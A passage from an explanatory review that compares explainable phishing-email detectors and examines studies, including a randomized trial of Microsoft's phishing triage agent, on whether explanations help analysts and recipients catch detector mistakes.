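1. The software cuts the email at 100 sentences and turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
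2. The selector gives every sentence a probability of being important.
3. In training, random draws based on these probabilities decide which sentences to keep. In the main tests, the detector keeps only the sentence with the highest probability.
4. The software replaces all the other sentences with zeros.
5. The classifier gives a verdict based on what is left.

The training emails have labels, but nobody has marked the sentences that make them phishing. The selector has to learn this from the training objective, which is to maximise

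I(X̃, Y) − λ I(X, X̃)

X is the email, X̃ is the selection, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards selections that reveal the label. The second penalises selections that reveal a lot of the email, because otherwise the selector could keep everything. The setting λ controls the size of the penalty.

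Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so the software minimises the classifier's error plus a penalty for each sentence. The penalty depends on how likely the sentence is to be selected and on the size of the numbers that represent it. Suppose the classifier gives the invented email the same scores as the running detector, and every sentence has the same penalty, with the signature counted as a sentence.

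| Sentences kept | Phishing score | Error, −ln(score) | Total at a fee of 0.1 | Total at a fee of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| First two | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| First only | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.50 |

With a penalty of 0.1, keeping all three sentences gives the lowest total. With a penalty of 0.2, dropping the signature gives a slightly lower total. The length of the explanation therefore depends partly on a setting the developer chose.

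### What the selection guarantees

When a selector passes only "Verify your account today" to the classifier, the classifier can't use any other sentence directly. Attention heatmaps and LIME scores don't guarantee that the highlighted text is all the classifier used. However, the selector reads the whole email, and nothing shows why it chose that sentence. A corpus artefact such as "hpl" could change the selection, and so the verdict, without appearing in the explanation.

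The selection can also encode the answer. For example, the selector could classify the whole email, then pick the greeting if it is phishing and the last line if it isn't. The classifier would only have to learn that a greeting means phishing. Its verdicts would be accurate, but the analyst would see only "Dear customer" as evidence that an email is phishing.

Nguyen and colleagues recognise this risk. They also train the classifier on random selections that keep each sentence with probability one half, a method adapted from Jethani and colleagues. This pushes the classifier to learn from the sentences' content. It doesn't rule out encoding, because every training round also updates the classifier on the selector's own choices, and it could still learn a code from those.

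The random selections and the penalty together raised accuracy from 98.92 to 99.33 per cent. This gain doesn't show whether they prevented encoding, since a detector that encodes the answer can be just as accurate. A better check would train a separate classifier on random selections only, as EVAL-X does, and give it the sentences that AI2TALE picked. If its accuracy were much lower than AI2TALE's, the sentences probably didn't contain enough evidence for the verdict.

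### How well one sentence predicts the label

An earlier version of the paper, *An Innovative Information Theory-based Approach to Tackle and Enhance The Transparency* (2024), describes the data as about 40,000 emails from seven collections, half of them phishing, with a random tenth held back for testing. Label accuracy is the share of emails the classifier labels correctly from one sentence. The other main measure is the share of selected phishing sentences that contain a persuasion cue, such as urgency or authority. The researchers used ChatGPT to list keywords for these cues.

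| Method | Label accuracy | Sentences with a persuasion cue |
|---|---|---|
| AI2TALE | 99.33% | 98.95% |
| AIM | 98.40% | 97.10% |
| INVASE | 98.30% | 97.20% |
| L2X | 98.25% | 97.20% |
| ICVH | 96.72% | 98.10% |
| VIBI | 96.65% | 94.99% |

On a test set of about 4,000 emails, AI2TALE made roughly 27 mistakes and AIM made 64. All six methods compared select evidence in a similar way, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a detector loses by basing its verdict only on the selected evidence.

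The high accuracy may partly reflect the choice of collections. Five of the seven are described as containing only phishing or fraud, so the legitimate half must have come from Enron and one other collection. A single sentence about gas trading would often be enough to identify an Enron email.

The persuasion measure is even harder to interpret. Every method scored at least 95 per cent, and the results include no score for randomly chosen sentences, which might also contain many of the keywords. The measure also concerns the attacker's technique rather than the basis for the detector's verdict.

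The same applies to a survey of 25 university students and staff, who rated the selected sentences from ten phishing emails. In 81 per cent of responses, they agreed the sentence would help persuade a reader to follow the email's instructions.

### Checking the sender's claim

PiMRef gives its neural networks a narrower job. They find who the email claims to be from and what it asks the reader to do, and a fixed rule then decides the verdict. As *PiMRef* describes it, the detector works in four steps:

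1. It renders the email as a page and reads the text from the image, so hidden characters have no effect.
2. A BERT model marks the words that claim an identity and the words that request an action.
3. A second model matches the identity to a knowledge base of 3,650 identities and 4,536 official email domains, allowing for misspellings. For a claim to be a colleague or an internal department, the expected domain is the recipient's own.
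4. The detector flags the email if the sender's domain is not an expected one and the email requests an action.

Suppose Anna receives the invented email from an address outside her company. PiMRef should mark "IT Help Desk" as an internal identity and "Verify your account" as the request. The sender's domain differs from Anna's, so it flags the email and can explain that the message claims to come from her IT department but has an outside address. Changing any one of these facts would change the verdict:

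| Version of the email | Identity claimed | Sender's domain | Action requested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Internal | Outside | Yes | Flagged |
| Sent by the real help desk | Internal | Anna's company | Yes | Passes |
| Signature removed | None | Outside | Yes | Passes |
| Request removed | Internal | Outside | No | Passes |

Unlike a text-only detector, PiMRef can distinguish the first two versions, and Anna can check the reason herself by looking at the address.

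As critics would expect, the opaque step has moved rather than disappeared, since nobody can see why the BERT model marked "IT Help Desk". But the model now outputs a small claim that a person can check, which is better than an unexplained score. The knowledge base is harder for Anna to check. A language model built it by searching the web, and in a sample of 100 identities, 97 per cent of the domains it found were correct and it found 93 per cent of the correct ones.

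### PiMRef's detection results

PiMRef's developers compared it with several other detectors, including HelpHed, a machine-learning detector that uses handcrafted features, and RSpamd, a widely used spam filter. Their SpearMail dataset contains 14,672 emails that a language model tailored to real researchers' public profiles.

| Detector | False alarms | Nazario caught | PhishPot caught | SpearMail caught |
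|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| ChatSpamDetector (GPT-4) | 9.9% | 36.6% | 100% | 76.0% |
| HelpHed (stacking version) | 14.6% | 91.5% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| RSpamd | 3.9% | 50.6% | 46.7% | 0.3% |

HelpHed caught the most SpearMail emails, but seems to have done so by recognising their format. When the developers reordered the parts of 500 of these emails, HelpHed caught 1.6 per cent and PiMRef caught 81 per cent. PiMRef typically takes about 0.05 seconds per email once an identity is in the knowledge base. Adding a new identity takes about seven minutes.

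In a field test on three volunteers' mailboxes, PiMRef caught all 87 simulated phishing emails. Its published precision of 90.29 per cent implies about ten false alarms among nearly 9,300 other emails. The results are encouraging, but three mailboxes can't represent a whole organisation.

The tests also favour PiMRef's definition of phishing, which requires a false identity and a request for action. One outside collection, E-PhishGen, had 8,308 emails, but the developers counted only the 2,529 that imitated real organisations. The detection rates therefore apply mainly to impersonation.

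PiMRef's false alarms often have accurate explanations. It flagged a genuine *Wall Street Journal* newsletter because the email came from the domain of the newspaper's parent company, Dow Jones. An analyst who knows the two are connected can dismiss the alert immediately, which would be harder with a list of word scores. On 90,155 legitimate emails from older collections, PiMRef raised 250 false alarms, and exempting ten frequent senders would have removed 216 of them.

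### A small study of PiMRef's explanations

The developers also asked 20 volunteers with computing backgrounds to judge ten emails. Five were phishing emails posing as conference or journal invitations, and five were genuine security notices. Ten volunteers saw only the emails, and the other ten also saw PiMRef's explanations.

The group with explanations was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the group without them. It was also faster, averaging 37 seconds per email rather than 50. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but answers of "unsure" counted as wrong, so part of it could come from people with explanations being more willing to give a definite answer.

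Separately, the group with explanations rated their helpfulness at 4.7 out of 5, which is a measure of opinion, not of accuracy.

No group in the study received a warning without reasons, so the results don't show how much the explanation added to the warning. The study also doesn't report how people responded when PiMRef was wrong. Measuring that requires larger trials designed for the purpose.

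### Reading a feature's effect directly

Greco, Desolda and Esposito (2023), in *Explaining Phishing Attacks*, come closest to Rudin's recommendation. They reduced each email to 18 features that they thought ordinary users could understand, such as the number of misspelled words, the age of a linked domain and whether a link's visible address differs from its destination. Their preferred model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

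raw score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + f₁₈(x₁₈)

Here b is a starting value, and each f gives the amount its feature adds at each possible value. The standard software can also include effects for pairs of features. In an invented example, the starting value is −2.0. The email's mismatched link adds 2.4, a new domain adds 1.5, suspicious words add 0.6 and correct spelling subtracts 0.3. If the other features add nothing, the raw score is 2.2, which gives a phishing probability of 0.90.

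These numbers make up the sum that the model calculated, so they need no sampling, kernel or baseline. An engineer can also inspect a whole curve. If the curve showed that more spelling mistakes made an email look safer, the engineer would know to check the training data before explaining any flags.

The model was also as accurate as the less readable ones:

| Model | Directly readable | Accuracy | Phishing caught |
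|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Yes | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Random forest | No | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Decision tree | Yes | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Support vector machine | No | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Deep neural network | No | 91.0% | 91.1% |

This supports Rudin's view for data of this kind. It doesn't show that a readable model can match a transformer on the full text, because all these models received the same 18 features. The task may also have been easier because the two classes came largely from different collections: about 78 per cent of the legitimate emails came from SpamAssassin, while all the phishing emails came from a collection described as Enron's.

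The warning can still omit the main reason. To keep users from getting used to one message, Greco and colleagues show a reason chosen at random from the three most influential features. In the invented example, the recipient might read only about the suspicious words, which added 0.6, and never learn about the mismatched link, which added 2.4.

### Phishing emails that each design would struggle with

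The table compares what the three designs could detect and explain, judging by the information each one uses. Nobody has tested them together on these cases.

| Phishing email | AI2TALE | PiMRef | Greco and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi, are you available?" with no name or link | Has only a harmless sentence to show | Has no identity to check | Trained only on emails with links |
| Exact copy of a bank's notice with a new link | Gets the same text as in the real notice | Can flag a wrong sender domain | Can flag a suspicious link |
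| Several requests that are suspicious only together | One sentence can't show the combination | Checks the identity, not whether the requests fit together | Has no feature for the combination |
| Message contained in an image | May have no text to select | Can read text in the image | Detects the image but not its message |
| Request from a colleague's hijacked account | Can use only unusual wording | Finds the correct domain and passes it | Can use only the features of the wording and link |

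A hijacked account is the hardest of these cases because the sender's address is genuine and the attacker can copy the colleague's style. *PiMRef* leaves these attacks to other defences, such as checking whether a message fits the sender's history or requiring a second person to approve a payment.

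## Whether explanations help people catch the detector's mistakes

A detector that shows its evidence will still sometimes be wrong, and someone has to notice when it is. Accepting a wrong verdict is called over-reliance. With email, this means treating a legitimate email as phishing because the detector flagged it, or a phishing email as safe because the detector missed it. A useful explanation helps people notice these mistakes without leading them to reject many correct verdicts.

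Neither Sajad U P's pilot nor PiMRef's user study can show whether explanations do this.

### What a fair test needs

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch mistakes. Suppose a detector judges 100 emails and gets 92 right. One group of people accepts every verdict and is 92 per cent accurate without catching any mistakes. Another group catches four of the eight mistakes but also rejects eight correct verdicts, so it is 88 per cent accurate. An explanation that only made the second group more likely to accept the detector's verdicts would have raised that group's accuracy.

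Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that when an AI system is much more accurate than people, blindly accepting its answers gives good results. If people do better with explanations in a study of such a system, they may have understood the system better or simply trusted it more.

A fair test therefore has to include emails that the detector got wrong and report the results for them separately. It needs both false alarms and missed phishing emails, since reasons for flagging an email may affect people differently from reasons for passing it. Each misclassified email should come with the kind of explanation the system would actually give.

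The test also needs at least three groups of people, assigned at random:

| What people get | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The email only | How well people do alone |
| The email and the verdict | The effect of the verdict, compared with the email only |
| The email, the verdict and the reasons | The effect of the reasons, compared with the verdict alone |

An extra group of participants could see explanations taken from other emails. If these helped people catch the detector's mistakes as well as the real explanations did, people would be responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

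Trust should also be measured separately. A questionnaire can show that people trust the detector more, but this is an improvement only if they trust it more when it is right.

Such tests take a lot of people. With the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

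Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who accept a given mistake. If 30 per cent of people accept a missed phishing email when they see only the verdict, and showing the reasons lowers this to 20 per cent, each group needs about 290 people, each judging one such email. Researchers can give each person more mistakes to judge, but people will become suspicious of a detector that is wrong too often.

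### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most informative trial with security analysts. The trial tested Microsoft's "agent", a product that examines emails employees have reported as suspicious and gives each one a verdict and a short written reason. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

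Bono recruited 167 analysts from outside the company and assigned them at random to three groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Shown |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them to be malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts to create mistakes to study.

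To create a missed phishing email, Bono marked a malicious email as safe and gave it a reason that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the reason the agent had written for a genuine one. Bono created false alarms the same way and checked that the false reasons didn't obviously conflict with the emails.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was right for four phishing emails and 19 harmless ones, and wrong for one phishing email and one harmless one. Bono told the aware group that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its safe verdicts were correct, which were the exact rates for these 25 emails.

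The table compares the decisions of the aware group and the control group on the same kinds of email. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | Phishing (right) | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Correctly passed | Safe (right) | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| False alarm | Phishing (wrong) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
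| Missed phishing email | Safe (wrong) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The last row is strong evidence of over-reliance. Each analyst judged one phishing email that the agent had missed. Of the 56 analysts who had the agent's verdict and reasons, 26 (46 per cent) accepted the wrong verdict, while 9 of the 52 working alone (17 per cent) missed the phishing email. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

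The results for false alarms are harder to interpret. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, because the six-point difference was not statistically significant and the aware group spent more time on malicious emails. But the same rough calculation gives an interval for that difference from 13 points fewer mistakes to 24 points more. The control group also got nearly half of these harmless emails wrong without any help, so the emails were evidently difficult. The agent didn't make analysts clearly worse at spotting false alarms, but the trial doesn't show that they are good at it.

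The trial also shows how overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. The rates in the table imply that the control group judged about 68 per cent of the emails correctly, and the aware group about 83 per cent. But the aware group made nearly three times as many mistakes on the phishing emails the agent missed. The agent alone was right about 92 per cent of the emails in each queue, so analysts working with it were less accurate overall than it was.

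### What could have caused the over-reliance

The trial can't show how much of this effect came from the reasons, because no group was given the verdict without them. The verdict, "Not Malicious", was on the main screen and might have produced the whole effect by itself. The reasons were in a separate text file, in a folder with the screenshots and other evidence, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened the file.

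The order of the emails could also have contributed. In the aware group, the missed phishing email came somewhere among the last 20, surrounded by harmless emails. In the control group, it could be anywhere in the queue. Analysts may have become less careful after a long run of harmless emails, even without seeing a verdict. The blind group could help test this because it had the same order but no verdicts, but Bono doesn't give the blind group's results for the planted mistakes.

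The payment scheme also gave analysts a reason to agree with the agent. They earned four points for each phishing email they identified correctly and one for each harmless email. Bono ranked them on a combination of accuracy and speed and paid the top tenth $85. An analyst who accepted every verdict without opening the evidence would have scored 35 of a possible 40 points in very little time. Judging by the published rates, the aware group probably averaged about 33.

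Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a standard rule for choices like this. An analyst should treat an alert as real if its probability of being real is at least

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If we use the trial's points as costs, this is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. An email that the agent passed had only a 5 per cent chance of being phishing, so the best choice was to pass it unless the analyst found further evidence. Over-reliance in this trial may therefore have been a sensible response to the incentives. A company that judges its analysts mainly by how many emails they get through would create similar ones. (Chowdhury and Tanvir's own results come from simulated decision rules applied to network data, so they aren't evidence of how analysts behave.)

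### The 6.5-fold gain and the case for hiding safe mail

The trial's headline result is that the aware group, working with the agent, found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, which worked through every email. The aware group also judged all 25 emails, but Bono calculated their rate as if they had reviewed only those the agent flagged. The product normally closes the other emails without showing them to anyone.

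The number of phishing emails an analyst finds per minute is:

share of emails that are phishing × share of those the analyst recognises / average minutes per email

Most of the gain comes from the first part of this formula. In the sample, 11.8 per cent of the emails were malicious. If a perfect agent removes all the harmless ones, every remaining email is malicious, which is 8.5 times the original share. The actual gain was smaller because the aware group spent longer on malicious emails, an average of 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9 for the control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but the totals for the whole queue only make sense in minutes.)

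Bono used the blind group to estimate how much of the gain came from removing safe mail and how much from showing the verdict and reasons:

| Malicious emails | Agent's precision and recall | Gain | From removing safe mail | From the verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% | 17% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

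Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious emails that the agent flags. Bono says 80 per cent is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, so the 5.0 and 3.1 figures are probably better guides than 6.5. In every case, most of the gain would be possible without any explanation.

Bono argues that the product should keep hiding the mail it judges safe, because analysts who see that verdict usually agree with it, so their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The trial supports the point about time. At the aware group's average speed, the 20 emails that the agent passed took about 37 of the 50 minutes, and each analyst found about half a phishing email among them on average.

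The point about protection is weaker. The aware group still caught 54 per cent of the missed phishing emails, and analysts can't catch any of the emails they never see. For an agent with 80 per cent recall, the trial's rates give these results:

| How the team works | Phishing emails caught |
|---|---|
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 79% |
| Analysts review everything, with the agent's verdicts and reasons | 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54% = 81% |
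| Analysts review only flagged emails | 0.8 × 88% = 70% |

Bono reports that the difference between 79 and 70 per cent was not statistically significant after adjusting for the analysts' experience (p = 0.497), and concludes that the agent raises productivity without reducing protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a loss of several points. The 11 points between 81 and 70 per cent are the phishing emails that the analysts caught among those the agent had passed. If safe mail were hidden, analysts would match the control group's 79 per cent only if the agent's recall were about 90 per cent, since 0.9 × 88 is about 79.

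Whether to hide safe mail therefore depends on the agent's recall on a company's own email and on how much harm a missed attack would do. A team could estimate this recall by having analysts review a random sample of the hidden emails. The analysts should not see the agent's verdict, because the control group missed far fewer of the planted phishing emails than the aware group did.

### Studies of SHAP and alert screens

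*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) compared a model's output with and without reasons, which Bono's trial did not do. The two experiments had 159 participants in total, mostly students. The tasks did not involve email, but they resembled an analyst's job of deciding whether each alert from a classifier was correct.

In the larger experiment, 102 undergraduates judged cases where a model had predicted that someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten cases twice, first with the person's details and the model's confidence, then with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59 per cent without SHAP and 61 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.346).

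A result like this can mean that a study was too small to detect an effect. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which showed that any difference was probably smaller than five points. The design even gave SHAP a slight advantage, because people saw the SHAP values only when they judged a case for the second time.

The other experiment had 57 participants and used predictions about students' maths grades. It also found no significant effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one in either direction.

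The SHAP values changed how people reasoned but didn't make their decisions measurably better. In one case from the grades experiment, SHAP gave a high score to the student's number of absences. Of the 29 people who saw the SHAP values, 11 mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 people who didn't see them. So SHAP can draw attention to a detail that people would otherwise overlook.

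People in the income experiment mentioned the model's confidence score more often than any other evidence except the details of the case. This is a concern for phishing too, because a detector can give a high confidence score to an email it has misclassified.

The experiments covered only cases the model had flagged, so they are relevant to false alarms but not to missed phishing emails. They also used a few named features, such as age or absences. A list of word scores for a long email would probably be harder to use, but these results don't show how much harder.

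A newer study, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), seems to show much larger benefits. It compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendations about security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Trust score (0 to 100) |
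|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 |
| "What if" explanation | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 |

A "what if" explanation states what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. Some had sliders that let people change a value and see the effect.

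The differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but there were only 96 decisions for each type of explanation, so the gap between 65 and 82 per cent amounts to about 17 decisions. No group received a recommendation without an explanation, although the confidence bar comes close to that.

The bigger problem is that Rajhans doesn't report how often the system was wrong or what people did when it was. If the system's recommendations were mostly right, people could have improved their scores by agreeing with it more often. Rajhans says inexperienced participants relied too much on the written reasons, but gives no figures for this.

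Two of the other measures also have misleading names. "Trust calibration" should mean that people trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, but Rajhans measured it with a questionnaire about trust in automation. Rajhans reports that the combined explanation had the highest rate of "justified" changes of mind, at 23 per cent, but the paper defines this as any change of mind after reading an explanation, whether or not the new decision was correct. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the design recommendations as preliminary because the sample was small.

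### Advice for the people who receive the emails

Recipients may depend more than analysts on what a warning says. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of partly wrong advice by asking 489 people to judge emails with and without guidance. One group got generic advice, one got accurate advice about the particular email, and one got "realistic" advice, which was also specific to the email but contained some errors.

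Accurate advice about the email worked better than generic tips, but errors in it could make people less accurate. *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers, concludes that wrong advice can do more harm than good. This is true of an individual email, but a system whose advice is usually right could still help people overall. As in Bono's trial, the average effect depends on how often the system is wrong and how many people notice.

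Whether people can catch a mistake also depends on the kind of advice they get. *PhishED*, an earlier paper by three of Saka's co-authors (Jenkins, Kokciyan and Vaniea, 2022), describes a tool that gives feedback on emails people report. The tool can point out that an email mentions PayPal but its links don't lead to PayPal's official website. A recipient who knows PayPal's real address could check this by looking at the link. It would be much harder to check a statement that the email's tone is typical of phishing.

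Another experiment, with 465 people, tested the effect of reasons directly. Participants judged phishing emails with the help of an automated aid that sometimes gave reasons for its decision. The aid appeared as a human character, as an AI or as plain text. It helped whether it appeared as a human character or an AI. Giving reasons helped when the aid appeared as a human character but not when it appeared as an AI. Telling people whether they had been right increased their trust in every kind of aid.

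A phishing detector is more like the AI aid, so this result gives little support for adding reasons to its verdicts. It also suggests that people respond to who seems to be giving the reasons as well as to the reasons themselves. But knowing whether the aid helped overall doesn't tell us whether people noticed when it was wrong.

### Warnings that people obey when they are false

*Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) tested written warnings on 750 people. To keep participants from looking out for phishing, the researchers told them the study was a test of a new email program. The inbox contained 12 genuine emails and two phishing emails. Anyone who clicked a phishing link got a warning and could then go back or continue to the website. One genuine email triggered the same kind of warning, as a deliberate false alarm.

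There were five groups of 150 people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 wrote the warnings for four of the groups. Each model wrote one set that named a suspicious feature of the email and another that described what would have made the email safe. Experts wrote the warnings for the fifth group, whose results came from an earlier experiment with the same emails.

A good explanation should lead few people to continue after a true warning, and many to continue after a false one. This table combines the results for the two language models:

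| Type of explanation | Continued after a true warning | Continued after the false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Names a suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Describes what would have made the email safe | 12.0% | 10.0% |

People responded to false warnings almost the same way they responded to true ones. They stayed away from a genuine website after 86 to 90 per cent of the false warnings. The differences between the two types of explanation were not statistically significant.

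According to the paper's method section, a higher figure is better for a false warning because it means people recognised the mistake. The abstract contradicts this by presenting the lower figure for the false warning as an advantage of describing what would have made the email safe. By the method section's standard, this type of explanation did slightly worse on both measures, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

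People's opinions of the warnings were also a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated Llama's warnings as significantly easier to understand than the experts'. But when Llama's warnings named a suspicious feature, 14.6 per cent of people continued to the phishing site, the highest rate of any group. The lowest rate was 7.5 per cent, for the same type of warning written by Claude. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that Claude's warnings were safer.

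All five groups had explanations, so the experiment can't show what the explanations added. Cau and colleagues left out a group with generic warnings because the earlier experiment had included one. In that experiment, 20.8 per cent of people continued to a phishing site after a generic warning and 11.8 per cent after one with an explanation (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that explanations make people more likely to obey a correct warning, but not that they help people tell correct warnings from false ones.

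None of these warnings could help with a phishing email that the detector missed, because such an email triggers no warning. An email program could explain why the detector passed an email, but the result for missed phishing emails in Bono's trial suggests that this might make people less careful.

### Whether mistakes are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when they make mistakes much easier to find.

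They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, slightly less often than people working alone in pilot tests. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's supposed path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The results mostly fitted the theory:

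- On the largest mazes, people who had the path highlighted accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who had only the suggestion. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference.
- A path written out in words, such as "left, up, right", did no better than the suggestion alone. Following it took too much effort.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people had this version.
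- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This is good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze. People can spot a wrong path because it crosses a wall, and a path that reaches the exit without crossing one shows that the answer is right. The blue path also marks the mistake itself, which the researchers could do because they knew the right answer. If a phishing detector could mark its own mistakes that reliably, it could correct them.

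A reason for flagging an email is rarely proof in this sense. Suppose the company's real help desk sends the invented email and the detector flags it. Anna, the recipient, could get any of these reasons:

| Reason | What Anna finds when she checks | Does it reveal the false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| "Verify your account" had the highest word score | The email contains those words | No |
| The email pressures you to verify your account today | It does ask for this | No |
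| The email claims to be from your IT department but comes from outside the company | The address belongs to the company | Yes |

All three reasons are easy to check, but only the one about the sender helps Anna find the mistake. The other two are true of the email whether it is genuine or not, so checking them could make her more confident in the wrong verdict. For phishing, the theory must also require that the reason would usually turn out to be false, or obviously irrelevant, when the verdict is wrong.

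Cau and colleagues' false warning was based on a real mismatch between a link's text and the address it led to, as when a link labelled "click here" leads to Facebook. Anyone who checked the link would have found the mismatch. To recognize the warning as false, they would also have had to know that such mismatches are common in genuine emails.

The condition could also help explain why missed phishing emails were accepted more often than false alarms in Bono's trial. In the published examples, the agent supports a malicious verdict with something specific that an analyst can look up, a link to a suspicious domain. It supports a safe verdict mostly by saying that it found no evidence of phishing. To check that, an analyst has to examine the whole email again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The order of the emails and the payment scheme could also explain the difference.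 Bono also chose false reasons that wouldn't obviously conflict with the emails, which made the planted mistakes harder to find than some real ones might be.

The lack of benefit from SHAP is also consistent with this. People in Weerts and colleagues' income experiment had only five details to consider, and showing a SHAP value next to each one didn't make it easier to tell whether the prediction was right.

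The 465-person experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. If reasons help by making answers easier to check, they should help about equally whether the aid looks like a human or an AI. They helped only when the aid looked human, so the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation.

None of the email studies measured how long people took to check a reason, so these comparisons only show that the theory is plausible for phishing. A direct test would show three groups the same emails and verdicts. One group would get no reasons, one would get word scores, and one would get a claim about the sender that people could check in a few seconds. The verdicts would include both false alarms and missed phishing emails. If the theory is right, the group given the claim about the sender should accept fewer false alarms than the other groups when the claim is wrong. But it should do no better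 on a phishing email from a colleague's hijacked account, because the sender's address is genuine.
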